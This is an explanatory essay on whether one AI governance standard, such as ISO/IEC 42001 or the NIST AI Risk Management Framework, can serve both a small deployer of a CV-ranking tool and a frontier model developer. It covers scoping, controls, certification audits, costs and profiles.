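# Can one AI governance standard serve both frontier developers and small deployers?

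## Two kinds of organisation and what a governance standard asks of them

An AI governance standard is a written set of requirements or recommendations for how an organisation controls the AI that it builds or uses. It covers who is responsible for the AI, how staff assess the risks, which records they keep and what they do after a fault. Standards bodies, governments and legislatures have issued many such texts since 2023. Some are meant for organisations of any size, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a standard has to work both for an office manager who has bought a piece of software and for the safety staff of a company whose models are among the most capable in the world. Two invented organisations illustrate how much those readers differ.

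### A recruitment agency and a frontier developer

The recruitment agency has twelve people, none of whom write code, and fills office jobs for local employers. It subscribes to a tool that ranks CVs, sold by a software company that rents the underlying model from a third firm. That model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into their products.

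The harm the agency could do is to treat job seekers unfairly. Suppose the tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. Parents and people who have been ill drop to the bottom of the list, no recruiter reads their CVs, and none of them learns why. The European Commission, on its page *AI Act*, gives hiring as an example of where unfair disadvantage is hard to establish, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes CV-sorting software as high-risk because of how it is used, which subjects it to strict requirements. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the Commission's draft, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

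The agency sees the CVs that go in, the ranking that comes out and the people who get interviews. It can complain to the software company, cancel the subscription, or tell its recruiters to read the bottom of the list as well as the top, but it cannot see the training data or alter the model. Many small firms are in this position, as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) heard when it consulted on a self-assessment questionnaire about AI management. DSIT's response, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, reports that organisations that rent AI often cannot see the vendor's internal processes and training data, and so find questions about bias or the origin of data hard to answer. Respondents added that small firms often lack the time, funding and staff for AI governance. The accountants' institute ICAEW told the same consultation that most small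 and medium-sized firms use AI models rather than build them, and that many would struggle to understand the questions.

A frontier developer trains a model near the limit of current capability. It employs researchers, engineers, security staff and lawyers, and it can pay for the computing this training requires. It has to consider harms on a much larger scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists easier production of deceptive or harmful content, offensive cyber capabilities that threaten national security, and biased outputs that deepen inequality. Flaws in the model can also spread to other firms' products. If the model is biased against applicants with career gaps, every hiring product built on it may have the same bias, including the agency's.

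The developer can inspect its training data, test the model before release, retrain it, add safeguards, restrict who may use it or withhold it. But it has a poor view of how the model is used, and may not know that the agency exists. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends partly on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which systems they put around it, and that methods for foreseeing misuse are still immature. The agency sees the model in use every day but cannot change it.

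The difference in staff matters as soon as a text assigns responsibilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects developers of the riskiest models to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people who hold them must get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A frontier developer can meet these expectations through its organisation chart and budget. The agency would need a third of its workforce just to give each responsibility to a different person.

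### Provider and deployer

European law classifies the two organisations by role. Under the AI Act's definitions, as set out by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The agency is therefore a deployer, the frontier developer is a model provider, and the software company between them is a system provider.

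An organisation is a provider or a deployer only in relation to a particular system. If the frontier developer uses the same CV tool to hire its own engineers, it is a deployer of that tool and has the same obligations as the agency. If the agency commissions its own ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes a provider, even with a staff of twelve. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats such changes of role as a separate topic and counts six main kinds of actor, including importers and distributors. A standard that classifies organisations once, by type of company, will misclassify some of them.

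### Size and risk

The agency is smaller than the developer, but that alone does not make it less dangerous. European law defines size and risk separately. Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The size classes are based on headcount and finances, and do not refer to what a firm's AI can do. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and a small mid-cap (SMC) fewer than 750, and each class also has financial limits. The European Union wrote both classes into the AI Act when it amended the law in 2026.

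| | Harm falls mainly on people the organisation deals with | Harm can spread through society |
|---|---|---|
| **Small organisation** | The recruitment agency with its CV-ranking tool | A laboratory of forty researchers that trains a powerful model on rented computers |
| **Large organisation** | An insurer with 20,000 staff that uses AI to summarise meetings and draft routine letters | The frontier developer |

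The small laboratory and the insurer are the difficult cases. A rule that gave smaller organisations lighter duties would relieve the laboratory, whose model might be as dangerous as the frontier developer's, but leave the insurer with the full set of duties for using AI on its meeting notes. A rule based only on risk would require the laboratory's forty researchers to provide the same committees, audits and reports as a company many times their size.

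The table is coarse, and its left-hand column does not mean "safe". The agency's tool matters a great deal to an applicant who never gets an interview. A twelve-person firm that used AI only to tidy up its emails would sit in the same cell with far less at stake. The G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also cites OECD figures showing that SMEs make up 99% of businesses and employ two out of three workers, so minor faults in how they use AI can add up.

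### The documents and their force

Five kinds of document bear on these organisations, and people often call all of them "standards".

A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, handles risk and corrects faults, rather than how a product must perform. Expert committees write such standards within the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the one for AI and has the same broad structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security. Adoption is voluntary. An organisation can pay an accredited auditor to certify that it complies, and customers may insist on the certificate. The standard does not specify which risks are unacceptable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) observes that context, contract or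 law has to determine this.

A voluntary framework is looser still. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations declare that they follow the framework, since there is no certificate for it. Legislation can still give such a framework legal weight. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI law recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for a defence in court, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

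The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act binds the organisations it covers whether or not they sign up to it, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027.

The AI Act states in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission says it requests these standards from the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts them, with experts who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who meets the standard then has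 a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat the provider as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Using the standard is optional, but a provider who doesn't use it must show compliance without that presumption.

These standards have come slowly. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. So far the Official Journal cites only one, EN 18286, on quality management, which took legal effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. ISO/IEC 42001 could not be used instead because, in the Commission's view, its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. An ISO/IEC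 42001 certificate therefore brings no presumption of conformity.

CEN-CENELEC's announcement *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as one for organisations that provide AI systems. In this case, the provider is the software company that sells the CV tool. The one harmonised standard in force therefore covers neither the agency, which only uses a system, nor the frontier developer, which here supplies a model.

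The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the Parliament's briefing, it carries no presumption of conformity. A frontier developer that signs the code gains a recognised way to show compliance, but less legal protection than a standard would give.

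Who sits on the drafting committees matters too, since an agency of twelve people can hardly spare someone to attend. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to European standard-setting that would speed it up and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The following month the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in the drafting of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

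### Three meanings of "one standard"

Someone who wants a single standard for all organisations may have any of three things in mind.

In the strictest version, the requirements are identical, and the agency and the developer work through the same list. The British questionnaire came close to this. DSIT designed it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, regardless of its size or line of work. Most of the 65 responses it analysed were favourable, but many asked for separate pathways by size and role. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not publish the tool and would write guidance for small deployers instead. The consultation was small and mostly about whether people could use the form, so it is better evidence about questionnaires than about the practices they cover.

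"One standard" can also mean, more loosely, a common core with added modules. Every organisation follows the same basic text, and those with particular risks also follow a supplement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as foundations that narrower standards put into operation. Its example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce confident falsehoods. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention the problem. Under its nearest control (a measure for reducing a risk), organisations define how they will verify and validate their systems. NIST's supplement for generative AI names hallucination as a risk and recommends technical safeguards against it. Outside bodies can also write modules. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers developers of such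 models guidance that fits the NIST framework and ISO's risk standards.

In its weakest sense, a single standard is a shared vocabulary and process. General risk standards prescribe a sequence: set the scope, identify risks, analyse them, evaluate whether they are acceptable, and reduce them. The agency might identify the risk that its tool marks down applicants with career gaps, count how many of them reach an interview, decide that the number is too low, and have a recruiter read every CV. The developer might identify the risk that its model helps attackers break into computer networks, test the model on that task, compare the result with a limit set in advance, and restrict access. Both would have followed the same steps, but none of the measures one took would be useful to the other.

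Each of these meanings needs its own argument. The two organisations can share a term like "risk assessment" and still may not be able to share a checklist, and a checklist that fails them both would not weaken the case for a common core.

One argument against common templates is that they dilute the duties of frontier developers. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that they often remain abstract. A developer could therefore satisfy the text without dealing with its gravest risks. An argument for common templates is that they spread basic practice to firms that would otherwise have none. This is the aim of the G7 toolkit, which adapts principles written for developers of advanced AI to small businesses that only use it.

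## How ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own scope, and what its certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), is open to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, "regardless of size, type and nature". Its definition of an organisation includes corporations, charities, public authorities and sole traders. The recruitment agency and the frontier developer would therefore work from the same text.

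ISO/IEC 42001 can serve both frontier developers and small deployers because most of its clauses require an organisation to make a decision, record it and act on it, but seldom prescribe what the decision should be. The standard explains in its introduction that it avoids specific guidance on management processes and leaves organisations to draw on other standards and their own experience. CEN adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, making it a European standard, though not a harmonised one.

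### Clauses 4 to 10

The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements begin at clause 4, and an organisation must meet all of them to be certified.

Under Clause 4, on context, the organisation identifies the external and internal issues that affect its use of AI, such as laws, contracts, competitors and its own policies. It lists the people and bodies with an interest and decides which of their requirements it will address. For the agency, these people and bodies would include job seekers, the employers who pay it, the software company and the regulator. The organisation must also work out its role for each AI system, because that role can determine which requirements and controls apply and to what extent.

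The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 use "deployer" differently, which can mislead readers who know European law. The agency is a deployer under the Act, but under the standard it would be an AI customer, a category that includes AI users. The standard lists "AI deployers" among AI producers, along with developers and testers. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certification body ISOQAR, describes an AI producer as an organisation that designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI. The frontier developer is a producer, and also a provider when it sells access to its models. Once an organisation has settled its roles, it sets and records the boundaries of its management system, which are called its scope.

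Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, supply the resources, and assign responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance. In the agency, the owner could write a one-page policy and give both tasks to the office manager. The developer would need a policy that fits with its existing rules on security, privacy and product release, and people in several departments to carry it out.

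Clause 6, on planning, requires two assessments. For the risk assessment, the organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, then judges its risks against them and chooses how to treat those it won't accept. The impact assessment covers what the AI system could do to individuals, groups and society. Davies notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that it has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The agency would consider both an applicant whom the tool ranks low because of a career gap and a recruiter who treats the ranking as final and stops reading CVs. The developer would have to consider millions of users and other firms' products. Clause 6 also requires objectives for AI and a plan for reaching them.

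Clause 7 covers support: money, competent staff, awareness, communication and control of documents. An organisation needs evidence of competence, so the agency should be able to show that its recruiters have learned what the tool does and where it goes wrong. Under clause 8, on operation, the organisation carries out the assessments and treatments it designed under clause 6 and keeps the results.

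Clause 9 requires the organisation to measure how its system performs, run internal audits and have management review the findings. Davies points out that the organisation can choose what to measure. The agency might count how many applicants with career gaps reach an interview, while the developer might track how often users get past a safeguard. Clause 10, on improvement, applies when something has gone wrong. If the agency discovers that nobody has read the bottom of the ranking for three months, it has to correct the lapse and remove its cause, perhaps by naming a recruiter to do the reading each week.

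### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

The clauses describe how to run the system. The specific measures are in Annex A, which has 38 controls under nine objectives, by Dhiman's count. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a policy, process or device. According to a note in the standard, controls do not always have the intended effect. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, and Annex C lists common sources of risk.

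An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It chooses the controls it needs to treat its own risks, then checks them against Annex A to see whether it has overlooked any. It can also add controls of its own. It then draws up a Statement of Applicability, which lists every necessary control and gives a reason for each inclusion and exclusion. The statement must reflect all the risks the organisation has identified and the controls that address them.

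Each organisation would first define its scope. ISOQAR's sample scope statements include the organisation's role, the AI system, its users and the version of the Statement of Applicability. Following that pattern, the agency could describe its scope as its own recruiters' use of a bought-in tool to rank CVs, in the role of AI user. The developer could describe its scope as training, testing and supplying general-purpose models, in the roles of AI producer and AI provider. The table sketches what the two Statements of Applicability might then contain, using Davies's description of the nine groups of controls.

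| Controls in Annex A | Recruitment agency | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Policies related to AI | Keeps them: one page on when recruiters may rely on the ranking | Keeps them: policies on training, release, security and acceptable use |
| Internal organisation | Keeps them: the office manager is responsible, and recruiters take concerns to the owner | Keeps them: a named person for each model, and a channel for staff who object to a release |
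| Resources for AI systems | Keeps part: a record of the tool, the vendor and the trained staff | Keeps them: inventories of data, software, computing clusters and specialists |
| Assessing impacts | Keeps them: effects on job seekers | Keeps them: effects on users, on people who meet the model through other products, and on society |
| AI system life cycle | Leaves out design and development; keeps monitoring in use | Keeps them all, from specification to event logs |
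| Data for AI systems | Leaves out the origin and preparation of training data; keeps a check on the CVs it uploads | Keeps them all |
| Information for interested parties | Keeps them: a notice to applicants and a way to complain | Keeps them: documentation for customers and notice of incidents |
| Use of AI systems | Keeps them all | Could leave them out if its scope excludes its own use of AI |
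| Third parties and customers | Keeps them: the vendor's contract and the promises made to employers | Keeps them: data suppliers, computing suppliers and business customers |

The agency could justify leaving out the controls on training data by saying that it does not train or alter the model and that the vendor controls the data. That is a fair reason, but if the model learned from its training data to mark down career gaps, applicants suffer whether or not the agency has a control for data. The agency therefore has to treat the risk in some other way, for example by asking the vendor, under the controls for third parties, for its bias test results, and by reading every CV if the vendor doesn't answer.

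The controls that both organisations keep require very different work from each. To check data quality, an agency employee might open twenty uploaded CVs and see whether the tool has misread the employment dates. At the developer, the same control covers how it collects, filters and documents an enormous body of text, where a mistake could affect every later product. For the controls on third parties, the developer can write the terms that its customers must accept, while the agency mostly reads terms written by others.

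This design works fairly well for the two awkward cases from the earlier comparison of size and risk, because the work required depends on what each organisation does with AI. The laboratory of forty researchers is an AI producer, so it would struggle to justify leaving out controls on data, testing or monitoring, however few people it employs. The insurer with 20,000 staff can define its scope as the tool that summarises meetings and write a modest statement for it.

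### What the organisation decides for itself

The same freedom is a weakness when the standard is applied to developers of the most dangerous systems, first because they can choose which parts of the company it covers. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. Under the standard's definitions, if the management system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who direct that part. A frontier developer could in principle put its business products in scope and leave out the division that trains experimental models. The head of the products division would then sign the AI policy, and the chief executive need not be involved.

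An organisation's freedom to set its own scope has limits. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board that reproduces the rules for certifiers, requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The client must also address its connections with services outside the scope, such as shared computing facilities, and include them in its risk assessment. A developer could hardly certify a chatbot and exclude the team that monitors it. These checks test whether the proposed scope is complete, but they don't oblige a company to submit its most dangerous system for certification.

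The organisation also sets its own risk criteria, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives no figure for what is acceptable. Suppose 200 people apply through the agency in six months, 40 of them with a long career gap. The recruiters interview 20% of the applicants without a gap (32 of 160) and 10% of those with one (4 of 40). If the agency had decided beforehand that the lower rate must be at least four-fifths of the higher, it would have to act, since 10% is half of 20%. If it had set the limit at two-fifths, it could record the risk as acceptable. Discrimination law might still require it to act, because its AI policy must commit it to meeting legal requirements.

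For the frontier developer, the missing figure would be a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Two developers could test whether their models help attackers break into computer networks and get the same score. One might withhold its model and the other release it with extra monitoring, each following its own criteria. An auditor has to confirm that the client used its risk assessment to identify the necessary controls. The auditor can therefore object if the assessment describes a grave risk and the Statement of Applicability lists no control to treat it, but has much weaker grounds to object to the threshold the developer chose.

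The criteria rest on different definitions of risk. ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to the "effect of uncertainty" and adds that an effect can be positive or negative. As the first section explained, the AI Act counts only harm, and combines its probability with its severity.

The two definitions can lead to similar calculations in practice, since ISO/IEC 42001 notes that risk is often expressed as a combination of consequences and likelihood. But they differ in whose loss counts. An agency that thinks in terms of its own objectives wants to fill vacancies quickly and keep its clients. A tool that marks down parents may serve those objectives, and the agency might record the risk as a complaint or bad publicity. Under the AI Act's definition, the harm to the applicant counts whether or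 not it affects the agency.

The impact assessment partly closes this gap, because it makes the organisation consider effects on individuals and society. ISOQAR's guidance includes non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression among the rights to consider, and advises organisations to think about how such impacts turn into risks for themselves. The organisation's criteria still determine how much an impact counts in the final decision. European law removes part of that discretion. Nannini, Smith and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that CV ranking falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The law could therefore treat the tool as high-risk even if the agency rated it a minor risk by its own criteria.

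Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 reply that no fixed list would suit both the developer and the agency, because a list that covered most of what matters at the developer would be too long for the agency. It would also date quickly, since any test or limit the drafters had agreed on when they finished in December 2023 would have reflected that year's models. ISO/IEC 42001 states in its introduction that an organisation's needs and its uses of AI will change and that the organisation should review them from time to time. Davies, a data protection officer, finds the standard "light on detail", but thinks this suits organisations already developing their own frameworks and multinationals that want one framework for the whole group.

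The reply is convincing about a single list for everyone, but less so about conditional requirements. The standard already makes the applicability of controls depend on an organisation's role. It could also have required producers of general-purpose models to test for certain dangers and set limits before release, without affecting the agency. Such a requirement wouldn't need a number that would become outdated, because it could let each developer choose the level as long as they did so in advance. The broad duty to set risk criteria comes close to this, but it doesn't name any dangers or tests.

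### How a certifier audits the system

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which can seek accreditation from a national board such as NABCB. General rules for certifiers of management systems have existed for years, but ISO/IEC published the rules specific to AI in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025).

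The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the scope, the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other documents the standard requires to understand how the client has designed its system and whether it is ready for a full audit. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certification body, describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a discussion with top management. The auditors write a report on stage 1 and warn the client about weaknesses that could count as faults later.

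In Stage 2, according to NABCB, the auditors evaluate whether the client has implemented its system effectively and confirm that it follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch people at work and read records. At the agency, an auditor might ask a recruiter what she does with the bottom half of a ranking and then look for evidence that she did it last month. Auditors work from samples, and they must tell the client that this leaves some uncertainty in their conclusions.

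If the auditors find a major fault, the client must correct it, and the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. For a minor fault, the client needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision. The certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. If part of the organisation persistently or seriously fails the requirements, the certifier has to remove that part from the scope, and the certificate can remain valid for the rest.

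Much depends on the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The team must be competent in the technical areas within the client's scope. An auditor with this background should be able to judge the agency's records. To audit a frontier developer, the certifier would need people who understand how the largest models are trained and tested, and one year of AI-related work is a low minimum for that.

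The client can also withhold material. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether anything, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential for the audit team to see, and decides whether it can audit the system adequately without it. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access. Otherwise, the client may receive a certificate from auditors who have never seen its code or data. This is defensible for a management system, since auditors can examine test plans, results and decisions to establish that a company tests its models, but readers shouldn't mistake the audit for an inspection of the model.

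According to the AIQI Consortium, a newly founded organisation that is not yet fully operational may be able to obtain a certificate if it can show that it has suitable policies, procedures and governance structures. The certificate would then show that these exist, although the organisation would have had little opportunity to find out whether they work.

### The certificates that frontier developers hold

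Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and called itself one of the first frontier laboratories to do so. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the American board ANAB, issued the certificate. The announcement came about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so Schellman carried out the original audit without the final version of the AI-specific rules. The Cloud Security Alliance created or renewed its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry register, on 21 October 2025.

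In its announcement, Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, including rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. An audit of a management system supports the claim about the framework better than the claim about testing. Auditors can confirm that Anthropic has a testing process and follows it, but ISO/IEC 42006 does not require them to repeat the tests. Anthropic presents the certificate as an addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own rules for dangerous capabilities, including when it would hold back a model.

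The announcement does not list the models or teams that the certificate covers and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center. On a separate help page, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a credential for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs users of its consumer products to another page.

OpenAI describes a broader scope. Its *Security & privacy* page displays an ISO 42001 certification badge and states that the management system covers the company's consumer and business products and models, in its roles as AI producer and AI provider. The page doesn't list the role of AI user, so the scope may exclude how OpenAI's own staff use AI, for example to screen applicants or write code. It is also unclear whether "products and models" includes models that the company has trained but keeps for internal use. *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of the audits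 that apply to each product, has columns for three other standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001, so customers can't use it to clarify the scope.

Microsoft sells both access to general-purpose models and finished products, and it divides its certification by product. According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, one certificate covers only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, the assistants in its office software. Microsoft has separately announced a certification by Mastermind that covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which it offers models to developers. Neither certificate covers Microsoft's use of AI as a whole.

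A buyer who asks whether each of these three companies "has ISO 42001" will learn little, because all three will give the same answer. The useful information is in the scope and the Statement of Applicability. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certificate to identify the version of the statement it is based on, but an outsider can't tell from the version number alone which controls the company left out or which risks it accepted.

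The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The software company could therefore advertise that it has a certified management system, but could not put a mark on its CV tool that implied an auditor had approved the tool. The general rules for certifiers contain a note that a management system audit is "not a legal compliance audit", although the auditors do consider whether the system can keep the client within the law. A certificate also does not show that a model is safe. A developer with weak criteria could pass if it kept careful records and habitually followed its own procedures, and its model might be more dangerous than that of a competitor that never applied.

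### What a small firm pays

The certifier's fee depends mainly on how many days the audit takes. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time, and *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives figures that the firm attributes to that standard. The figures start from the organisation's role and the number of full-time equivalents, including contractors, whose work bears on the AI management system.

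| People in AI-related roles | AI user, developer or provider | AI producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 11–15 | 4 days | 6 days | 8 days |
| 26–45 | 6 days | 8.5 days | 11.5 days |
| 126–175 | 9 days | 13 days | 17.5 days |

The agency's audit would take four days if all twelve people counted in full, but it would probably take three and a half. Its eight recruiters each spend a quarter of their week with the tool, which amounts to two full-time posts, and adding the office manager would still leave the agency in the lowest band. The laboratory, as a producer with forty researchers, would need eight and a half days. The insurer has 20,000 staff but might have only ten in scope for its meeting tool, in which case its audit would take no longer than the agency's.

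These figures are starting points, because the general rules that NABCB reproduces also require a certifier to consider the complexity of the client, the risks of its activities, any outsourcing, the number of sites and the results of earlier audits. Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, which a frontier developer may well exceed. Within the table, audit time grows far more slowly than headcount. Twelve people in the role of AI user need four days, or one day for every three people, while 175 people with several roles need 17.5 days, or one day for every ten. The standard scales the audit down for a small firm, but the audit still takes about three times as many days per employee.

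A certifier must tell its clients about its fees, so the agency can ask for quotations. At an illustrative rate of €1,500 a day, four days would cost €6,000. The surveillance audits in the next two years and the recertification audit in the third would cost extra.

Staff time is likely to be the larger cost. The AIQI Consortium warns that audit time excludes the substantial effort of preparation and documentation. Someone at the agency has to write the policy, the two assessments and the Statement of Applicability, train colleagues, collect measurements and organise a management review. One day a week of the office manager's time for six months would come to 26 working days. There is also some waiting. *How long does ISO 42001 take*, by the compliance software vendor ISMS.online, allows one to two weeks for stage 1 and a further two to four weeks to correct the faults it reveals.

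Organisations that already follow other ISO standards have less work to do to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, prepared to use the standard for an AI assistant it had built for its staff. The company already had formal systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and environmental management, so when it compared them with the new standard, it could concentrate on AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continuous improvement. It did not single out leadership, roles, or awareness and training for new work. This is a single case, reported partly by the company's own employees while they were still putting the system in place. But it fits the AIQI Consortium's warning that organisations without such systems may lack regular reviews and formal risk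 management, and will have to build them first. Most twelve-person firms are probably in that position.

The rules that keep certifiers independent can make certification cost more for small firms. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to advise their clients on AI management or to carry out their clients' internal audits. A large company can ask one department to audit another, but a firm of twelve people whose office manager wrote most of the documents may struggle to find anyone on staff who can review them independently. The owner may then have to pay a consultant as well as the certifier.

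The agency would still have to do this work if the software company held a certificate. Microsoft tells Copilot customers that they can use the product's certificate in their own assessment, but must still engage an assessor for the controls and processes within their own organisation. Similarly, the CV tool vendor's certificate might help the agency choose a supplier, but it would not show whether the agency's recruiters read the CVs at the bottom of the list. The agency can have its recruiters read those CVs, and adopt most of the other practices in its Statement of Applicability, without paying for an audit. Its own certificate becomes worth the price when an employer makes certification a condition of a contract.

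## How NIST adapts one framework through profiles

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework, which is free to use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) offers voluntary guidance to organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, which may apply it "in varying degrees and capacities". Because the framework is so general, NIST and others write profiles, which are versions tailored to one technology, sector or use.

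### Functions, categories and subcategories

The Govern function covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, division of responsibility, training and inventory of AI systems. The other three functions can apply to a single system. The organisation uses Map to work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It uses Measure to test the system against seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, security and fairness. It uses Manage to rank the risks, decide what to do about them and prepare for failures.

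The functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided further into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should reach but does not prescribe a method. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests methods.

An organisation that achieves subcategory MANAGE 2.4 can override, disconnect or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so know it is their job.

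Suppose a recruiter at the agency notices that the CV tool has put every applicant with a foreign degree at the bottom. The office manager turns off the ranking, and the recruiters read the CVs in order of arrival until the software company explains the fault. Half a page of instructions would be enough, provided somebody has checked that the tool can display CVs unranked and that a colleague can turn off the ranking when the office manager is on holiday.

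The frontier developer has a much harder task, because many other firms' products stop working if it withdraws a model. It needs smaller steps than withdrawal as well, such as blocking one capability, suspending one customer or restoring the previous version. It has to decide who may order each step at any hour and what evidence they need, and then rehearse the steps. The laboratory of forty researchers could face a worse problem than either, because if it publishes its model for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies. It therefore has to decide before release whether the model should be available.

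In MANAGE 2.4, NIST does not specify how bad the results must be before an organisation acts, or how fast it must act. An agency whose only plan is to let its subscription lapse in December and a developer that rehearses a shutdown every month could both claim to have achieved it.

### How an organisation or an outside body makes a profile

NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles. An organisation writing its own profile starts with a particular use of AI and selects the outcomes that matter for that use, given its own legal obligations, risk tolerance and resources. It can then describe its current state and its target, and plan how to reach the target.

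NIST has developed this method in more detail for its older Cybersecurity Framework. It prepared examples for a draft guide that was open for comment until 15 October 2026. In these examples, the user matches documents and interview notes to the framework's outcomes, records assumptions and gaps, and then drafts a target from internal and industry references. TechInformed reports that the guide is about using AI to do this analysis. That might make the analysis affordable for a firm with no compliance staff.

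The agency could use the same method to write a two-page profile for its CV tool, covering eight or ten subcategories. For MANAGE 2.4, the current state might be "nobody knows how to turn off the ranking" and the target "two people can do it within an hour, and tried it in January". Unlike in a Statement of Applicability under ISO/IEC 42001, the agency would not have to explain why it left out the other sixty or so.

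When an outside body writes a profile for a whole technology, it also identifies risks that the technology creates or makes worse and adds suggested actions to the relevant subcategories.

### The Generative AI Profile and the firm of twelve

NIST published its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile. The risks include easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, confident false statements, harmful bias, leaks of personal data and faults in components bought from other firms.

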